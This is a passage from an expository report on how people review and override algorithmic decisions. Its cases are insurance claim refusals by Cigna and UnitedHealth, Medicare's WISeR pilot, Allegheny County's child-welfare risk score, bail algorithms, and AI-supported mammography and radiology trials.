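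Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of Dopke's refusals for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

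Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments to doctors. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and uses neither AI nor "an algorithm". On a separate page of rebuttals, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks, that refusals through PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. According to Cigna, most patients treated by doctors in its network should not receive a bill after a refusal.

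These figures are consistent with ProPublica's. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million in two months, which is possible for an insurer with 18 million members. Cigna and ProPublica disagree about what the doctors did. Cigna says a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim, in groups of no more than 50, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* in the trade publication Becker's. It has not explained how anyone could review a claim individually in 1.2 seconds. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

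Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and the signature was there to meet that requirement. Cigna could argue that mismatched codes need no medical judgement, and it points out that Medicare refuses such claims administratively, with no chance for the treating doctor to discuss the case with another doctor. But Cigna's letter to van Terheyden called his test "not medically necessary". Patients have sued over PxDx. Cigna's lawyers argued that the suits rest on a misunderstanding of how the process works, and InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that one of the cases has gone partly in the company's favour.

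### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

Cigna used a rules engine to select which claims went to its doctors. The dispute over nH Predict instead concerns a prediction about the patient. Many people who leave hospital after a serious illness need post-acute care, which is further care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary since renamed, used nH Predict to estimate what care these patients would need.

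*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how Medicare Advantage insurers refuse post-acute care. According to news coverage of the report's figures in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025), UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, and its refusal rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold. MACPAC gives the post-acute rate for 2020 as 10.9%, so most of the increase came after that year.

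The subcommittee linked the increase to UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, but its evidence is timing. UnitedHealth could have tightened its criteria or pressed its reviewers to save money in the same years. Humana and CVS also refused post-acute care far more often than other kinds of care.

AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates* cites a later comparison by federal inspectors, who found that naviHealth processed half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and refused 14%, while insurers that processed requests themselves refused 11%. AHCA/NCAL represents nursing homes, which lose money when insurers refuse admissions, but the figures come from the government. The gap is fairly small, and the requests naviHealth processed may have differed from the others, so this comparison doesn't isolate the software's effect either.

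The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023, in a case named after one of the patients, Gene Lokken. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an Optum spokesperson calls the tool "a guide" for telling families and providers what help a patient may need.

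Both descriptions could be accurate, because a clinician may sign every refusal and still follow the prediction nearly every time. The important questions are how often UnitedHealth's reviewers departed from nH Predict and what happened to them when they did. They would often have had reason to depart from it because, as Stanford Health Policy notes, tools that estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on who can help at home. A reviewer can find that out with a phone call, but this helps the patient only if the reviewer is free to act on the answer.

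The lawsuit may produce some of this evidence. A judge let part of it proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's news list for the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth must disclose internal records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, Law360 reports.

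The case is still far from a verdict. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on class certification to September 14. Certification would let them sue on behalf of other patients. By August, UnitedHealth was asking to add a new defence, the doctrine that courts should not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that the deadline for such changes passed more than a year ago.

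### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, used to require prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, hired technology companies to review requests for services that it considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators.

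CMS describes the same division of work as the insurers do. Mondaq (2026) quotes an agency statement that the companies may use AI, but that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay. The companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from refused claims, an incentive that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls "perverse". In March the group sued CMS for records on how the software performs and what safeguards exist, after the agency allegedly failed to answer a request for them.

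A clinician's signature is a weaker safeguard if the clinician works for a company that earns more from refusals. The loan officers Chen and colleagues studied sometimes had interests that conflicted with their employer's. Under WISeR, the conflict would be between the company and the patient, and the patient has no say in who reviews the request.

Early results were poor for patients. In Washington, one contractor approved just 47% of the requests it had decided by March 30, according to Health Care Uncovered. The newsletter also describes backlogs and patients waiting in pain in all six states, and it calls for CMS to end WISeR. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complains that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92% typical of Medicare Advantage.

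That comparison is weaker evidence against WISeR than it seems. Medicare Advantage plans require approval for a wide range of services, whereas CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected that doctors were overusing them. If CMS chose well, approval rates should be lower under WISeR. Some early refusals may also reflect incomplete paperwork from doctors who had never needed approval before. The delays are harder to excuse, because speed was one of the main reasons for using the software.

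Judging the refusals would require CMS to publish how many of them reviewers reversed after a second look, and why. Bair argues in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that the pilot will set a precedent, because software spreads more easily than clinical staff. He wants CMS to state clearly what the algorithms do and to measure how patients fare.

### What nobody has measured

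Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight of medical AI "symbolic reassurance" in a *Lancet* article that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises. They argue that clinicians lack the time to question the software's output, and that a single reviewer may not notice harm to particular groups of patients. They would move legal liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and use the software. Their argument is largely theoretical and concerns health care in general, but Cigna's 1.2-second reviews fit it well.

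Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents a commentary that lists four conditions for review to work: the clinician must understand the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Cigna's doctors had the formal authority to approve a claim, but former employees say the doctors never saw the patient's records and had no time to read them.

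It is unknown whether reviews in prior authorization meet these conditions. MACPAC, citing Mello and colleagues' paper in *Health Affairs*, reports that no study has compared rates of refusals, or of wrongful refusals, with and without automation. In the same paper, Mello and colleagues ask insurers for a simpler figure, the time people spend reviewing the files they refuse. Insurers have not shared it, according to the Becker's article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*.

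Appeals data do not show how many refusals are wrong. Medicare Advantage plans reversed nearly 82% of the refusals that patients appealed in 2023, but patients appeal only a small share. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 and the insurer reverses 82. At least those 82 refusals were probably wrong. The 900 that were not appealed may include hundreds more errors or hardly any, because the patients who appeal are likely to be those with the strongest cases. The figures also do not separate refusals that began with software from other refusals.

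An insurer could run the missing study with its own files. It could randomly assign referred requests either to clinicians who see an AI-written summary or to clinicians who see only the records, then have independent doctors decide the same requests without knowing what the clinicians decided. To also test how the software chooses which requests to refer, the insurer would have to mix in some that the software had approved. If clinicians refused many of those, refusals would depend partly on which requests the software referred.

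Without such a study, the case for requiring a clinician rests on opinion. Multiple states told MACPAC that human review is a necessary safeguard, and the commission recommends requiring it for every medical refusal in Medicaid. It reasons that experts can catch the software's mistakes, but it has no figures on how often they do.

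## Child protection calls in Allegheny County: workers override a risk score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has some of the evidence that is missing for health insurance. Its child protection workers see a computer-generated risk score when they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Soon after the county introduced the score, a technical fault made some scores wrong, which let researchers check whether the workers noticed.

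### How the score reaches the call screener

A case begins when someone, such as a teacher or a doctor, calls the county about a child. A call screener writes down the allegation, checks it against official records and adds the other members of the household. The county then either "screens in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screens it out. The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. The county has discretion over many others, and it makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

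Since August 2016, screeners have had access to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a learned model. It estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. They used 800 pieces of administrative data, including earlier child welfare cases, welfare benefits, criminal justice records and behavioural health records. That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped this prediction because a repeat report may not reflect serious abuse or neglect.

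Removal is also an imperfect measure of what happened to a child, because it directly records only what officials did. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that the child welfare system watches some families too closely, and that this bias carries over into tools like Allegheny's. A family that has often used public services also has more records for the model to count.

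The tool converts its estimate for each child into a score from 1 to 20, and the whole report gets the highest of these scores. The county had these rules in April 2024:

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number | Investigate |
| 1–12 | All aged 7 or older | A "low-risk protocol" label | Do not investigate |
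| Any other case | Any | The score | None |

Intake supervisors can override either default and, according to the county, regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot influence what they report.

The department's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, was online in 2026 and says the tool is still in use. It gives no thresholds, so the 2024 rules may have changed. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to these tools, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports that the federal government offered $6 million in 2026 for child welfare agencies to try predictive software.

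The county justifies the tool by arguing that screeners could not take in all the records available to them. Before 2016, they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But those risk levels came from the tool, so the figures only show how often screeners' decisions differed from its scores, and some of those decisions may have been good.

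### What workers did when the score was wrong

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the fault. Some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most were the same or nearly the same, but some differed by many points.

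The analysis covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. In that period the tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk of removal reached 18 on the 20-point scale. A screener could still close such a report with a supervisor's approval.

Workers screened in 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that received it by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken labels, the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled cases was somewhat wider than nine points. Some of the mislabelled cases that workers screened in may have deserved investigation, since a correct score of 17 also indicates high risk.

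Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in around 30% of cases if the score was correct or too high, but almost 60% if it was too low. The investigators' findings support those choices. After investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

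The workers had the caller's account of what was happening now, which the model did not use. They could also open the county's records, which still showed the correct family history that the faulty calculation left out.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers avoided both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The workers did respond to the tool's arrival. Before 2016, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. Yet they investigated such cases about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, so the displayed score cannot explain the whole increase. Perhaps the tool prompted workers to examine families' records more closely. A later experiment in Colorado also suggests this effect.

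The result calls for caution because the errors were not randomly assigned, and the recalculated scores sometimes used facts that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. The researchers think these changes mattered less than the zeros. They are less sure that the result would hold for new staff. These screeners had learned to read the raw records before they ever saw a score, and someone who has always worked with a score may not have that skill. Strong and Miller had the same worry about order processors who see only the hardest cases.

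### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with the decisions that would have resulted from following the score alone. If the county had followed the score alone, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points.

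The county says the tool reduces racial disparities. It cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that the racial gap in screen-in rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8 after the county introduced the tool. This finding and that of Cheng and colleagues can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers before they had it.

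A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, though. Whether they were better depends on which children were in danger, and neither screen-in rates nor removals measure danger directly.

### An experiment that measured harm to children

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records instead. They ran a randomised trial of a similar tool, built by the same team of developers, in a Colorado county that Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer County. Groups of about five workers met every weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for only about half of the households, chosen at random, and no score triggered an investigation by default. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

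Children whose households had a score available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though that estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, which is statistically significant. That is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial and those it did not.

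The workers achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score had been available, up from 6%. The teams also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes, which suggests that the score made it easier to piece together the family's past and left workers more attention for the new allegation. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes or described as unclear.

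This matters for referring hard cases to people. In the car-lending experiment described earlier, human underwriters fell further behind the algorithm as loans became more complex. The score helped Larimer's workers most on complex reports, but they combined it with an allegation that the model did not receive.

Grimon and Mills could not legally use the score alone to make decisions, so they estimated what would have happened if they had. They assumed that nobody would be harmed when the score closed a case that workers would have investigated, which favours the algorithm. Teams with the score still did at least as well as the score alone. The difference in harm is not statistically significant, although Grimon and Mills claim in their abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. The evidence on disparities is firmer, since using the score alone would have sent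 investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score.

The score seems to have helped teams treat low-scoring Black children more like other low-scoring children. Without the score, teams screened in low-scoring Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children. With it, the rates were similar. The sample included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

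The trial is also relevant to Allegheny's high-risk default. Among children with the maximum score whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Requiring teams who saw the score to investigate every such child would therefore have added little. A default might still help in a county where one screener decides with a supervisor rather than in a team of five.

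Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of similar discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool gave too much weight to the past and did not account for context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. Their criticism of the tool was accurate, but a worker with poor judgement could have made the same criticism.

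### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Most judges who set bail override an algorithm badly, even though they also know things it does not. In many American courts, an algorithm predicts the risk of misconduct if a defendant is released, and a judge then decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how well judges in one city did when they departed from the algorithm's recommendation. The researchers had to estimate part of this, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

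About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these better judges made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm did not have and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

Public pressure does not seem to turn the other judges into good ones. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their old habits soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

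A recommendation also affects judges separately from the prediction behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can presumably point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Allegheny's defaults may work similarly, since a supervisor who closes a high-risk report is solely accountable for that decision.

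### What makes an override informative

In Larimer County, a child with a score of 20 had a 48% chance of being removed from home within two years. Suppose workers receive 100 reports with that score and close 20 of them without an investigation. If they choose the 20 by tossing a coin, about ten will involve a child who would otherwise be removed. If they choose them because callers have explained that the violent adult has moved out, there might be only two. The callers' information leads to better decisions than the score alone could. Tossing a coin ignores the information in the score and adds none, as most of the judges' overrides did.

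Private information improves a decision only if it predicts the outcome and the expert gives it the right weight. A defendant's rudeness in court is private information because no database records it, but it may have little to do with whether he will return for trial. This probably also explains the difference between the loan officers and hiring managers discussed earlier.

Experts learn which facts matter from feedback, and these jobs provide little. Screeners may learn nothing more about a report they close unless somebody calls again, and the family often never hears that a report was made. Judges, like lenders, hear about only some of their mistakes. They will probably learn if a defendant they released commits a serious crime, but not if someone they jailed would have been harmless. This could explain why striking events sway so many judges. An agency could provide some of the missing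 feedback by regularly sending screeners figures on the reports they closed, including later hospital visits.

Overriding also takes time, because the expert has to find the fact that the model missed. Larimer's teams had that time for a difficult report, but Cigna's doctors didn't. In interviews summarised in Allegheny's review, some screeners reported feeling pressure to follow the tool or being reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Requiring a supervisor's approval adds to that work. It may stop some careless overrides, but it will also stop good ones when a screener is busy.

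These studies concern models that read database fields, and most of the decisions in them date from before 2023. They are good evidence of how people behave when they see a score, but the workers' advantage depended on information that the software of the time could not read. In Larimer County, the text of new allegations never reached the servers that held the model's data. Grimon and Mills think that giving some information only to the workers may even have helped, by reminding them that their own diligence mattered. A language model could read the screener's notes of the call, so much of what only the worker knew would become another input. The model would still have only the notes, while a screener can call the teacher back and ask who is living in the house now.

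## Breast cancer screening: a model sets how many radiologists look

Allegheny's screeners see a score and then decide each report themselves. In breast cancer screening, many Swedish regions have begun to use a learned model's score more modestly, to set how many radiologists examine each woman's images. The software does not clear or recall anyone. A randomised trial with more than 100,000 women compared this arrangement with the usual one, so the evidence is far better than for mortgages or health insurance.

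### One reader or two

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually about every two years. Radiologists find cancer in about five of every thousand women, and an early cancer may be a faint mark that one reader overlooks. European guidelines therefore recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany the two work independently, and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. Many countries are short of radiologists, and double reading takes up the time of two for each mammogram, though nearly all mammograms are normal.

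The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether every mammogram needs a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so a top score worked as a referral to a second expert. The program flagged the riskiest 1% or so as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive, meaning something that looks suspicious but is not cancer.

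The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were supposed to switch them on only at the end of their own reading. Mammograms that the software failed to process went through standard double reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this procedure or to standard double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the sixteen radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. The table combines the screening results with the follow-up results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

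| | With the model | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using the model found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The time saved may be less than 44%, because the researchers counted readings rather than time, and a radiologist who reads alone may spend longer on each one.

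### Why interval cancers matter most

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening has improved, because a programme could raise its rate mostly by finding more cancers that grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. Finding these cancers leads to treatment she doesn't need.

Interval cancers are a harder test. Doctors diagnose them after a normal screening result and before the next round, so screening did not catch them. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, explains in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that they are also typically more aggressive.

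The group screened with the model had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is just inside the limit of a 20% increase that the researchers had set beforehand. MASAI is therefore good evidence that most women can do without the second reader if the first one has the model, but not that the model reduces interval cancers, although Lund University promised "fewer missed cancer cases" in its announcement.

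Gommers and colleagues also report sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught. It was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with the model and 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. This difference is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening, so it does not show whether finding them helped the women.

Screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, and even at the favourable end of the confidence interval there would be only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Either screening caught them a round earlier than usual, which can spare a woman harsher treatment, or some of them never needed treatment.

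The types of cancer found mostly suggest earlier detection. Many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and some were of aggressive subtypes. The radiologists did not find more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. If the model leads to earlier detection, women screened with it should have fewer advanced cancers at their next screening.

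No method of reading mammograms could prevent every interval cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no abnormality in 69% of cases. Newer software may not flag many more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian mammograms. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers.

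### What the radiologists contributed

MASAI's radiologists often disagreed with the model. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high flag and judged the other 400 or so healthy enough to send home. Recalling all 400 could have raised false positives by half. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists should keep the final decision. Counting how many of the 400 later developed cancer would test that conclusion.

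The software set the number of readers, gave them a score and marked suspicious spots, so the trial doesn't show how much each change contributed. Sorting the mammograms may also change how radiologists judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a reading list with more cancers than usual may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. MASAI's researchers wanted such a shift, hoping that readers who knew the score would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

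Detection also rose in studies elsewhere that did not randomly assign women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark's national programme, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 while the reading workload fell by a third.

### When the radiologist sees the model's opinion

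A model can also serve as a second opinion on every case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* and found no benefit on average.

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with a model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and without the predictions, so the researchers could measure how a prediction changed an individual radiologist's estimate. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers defined accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five specialists.

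The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet radiologists who saw the predictions were no more accurate on average and took 4% longer. Clinical history, which the model did not have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

The radiologists took the model into account, since their estimates moved 18% closer to its predictions. They improved when the model gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

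Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a formula for how people combine two opinions. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability that the patient has the condition:

reported log-odds = b × (evidence from the model) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined the opinions perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count as evidence only what the model added to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the model's prediction much less weight than their own opinions. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the model's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray.

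Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance of disease, and the model predicts 30%. Compared with the usual 10%, 30% looks like further evidence of disease. With b at 0.26 and, for simplicity, d at 1, the radiologist raises the estimate to about 26%. But the model's prediction reflects the same shadow, which the radiologist has already counted. If the model usually gives about 45% to patients who have both the shadow and the disease, and 25% to those with only the shadow, then 30% is weak evidence against disease, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

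A radiologist who gave the model too little weight would still benefit from it, though less than they could, because their assessment would move in the right direction. But counting the same evidence twice can move the assessment in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this happened in 22.5% of readings.

The researchers conclude that radiologists and the model should mostly work on separate cases. The model would decide alone when its prediction is confident, and a radiologist would decide most of the others without seeing the prediction. For one common finding, radiologists would handle about half the cases if missing a disease were harmful enough.

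In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the Norwegian comparison, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave scores below 10 to about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists found. A programme that let the software clear every mammogram scoring below 10 would miss those cancers.

MASAI's radiologists may have done better with a model's opinion partly because they had months to get used to it and learned what happened to the women they recalled, while the chest radiologists had only instructions and fifty examples. The gain in detection in MASAI grew from about 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial, which Hernström and colleagues suggest could reflect such learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, notes that the early gain was not quite statistically significant, so the growth could also be due to chance. About 48% of the chest radiologists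 still improved with the model's help, and Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin which found that people who judged their own accuracy well gained the most.

In a related experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) found that people also put in less effort when a prediction was confident. They recommend automating the confident cases and giving people the uncertain ones. The best policy in their experiment did show people the prediction, but showing it added almost nothing.

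### When the advice is wrong

People can give a model too little weight on average and still make errors by following it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions and made some wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

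Five radiology societies cite this result in a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, as a sign that automation bias can weaken human oversight. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because software in ordinary practice is wrong much less often than it was in the experiment, and users get to know its typical mistakes. An insurer's doctor who starts from a suggested refusal has less chance to learn the software's mistakes.

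Experience seems to protect people better when they search for a specific abnormality. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, but the direction of the result agrees with the mammography experiment.

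Radiologists disagree with software less often as they use it in daily practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year, though individual radiologists still varied from rejecting almost none to rejecting half.

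The decline could mean that radiologists learned when the software was right, or that they stopped checking carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues favour the first explanation because patient mortality did not change, even though each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. But mortality is an imprecise measure of diagnostic accuracy, because a missed clot does not always kill and an unnecessary course of blood thinners usually doesn't either. A hospital could learn more by having independent experts re-read a random sample of the flagged scans that radiologists accepted.

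### When people and software do better together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but it did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

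Results like MASAI's therefore don't contradict the pooled analysis. Hernström and colleagues compared radiologists with and without the model. They had no group in which the model decided alone, so their results don't show whether the combination was better than the model. The chest X-ray experiment did test the model alone, and the model was more accurate than most of the people it assisted.

Results in the pooled experiments depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task, and on the kind of task. When people were better, adding the AI tended to improve on both, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make its results worse. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the software is wrong. Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when they had to choose between options, as a radiologist or loan officer does,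 and tended to do better when they created something, such as text or an image.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved the language models people use now. Many also gave every participant the same information as the AI, which removes the main advantage Allegheny's screeners had. The average is therefore a poor guide to cases where the expert can phone someone and learn a new fact, but a better guide to reading a mammogram, where the radiologist and the model look at the same picture.

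### Losing the skill

Even if experts improve decisions now, the software may gradually reduce their ability to do so. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. They also expect the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill that comes from regular practice, but the machine now does the work that gave the operator that practice.

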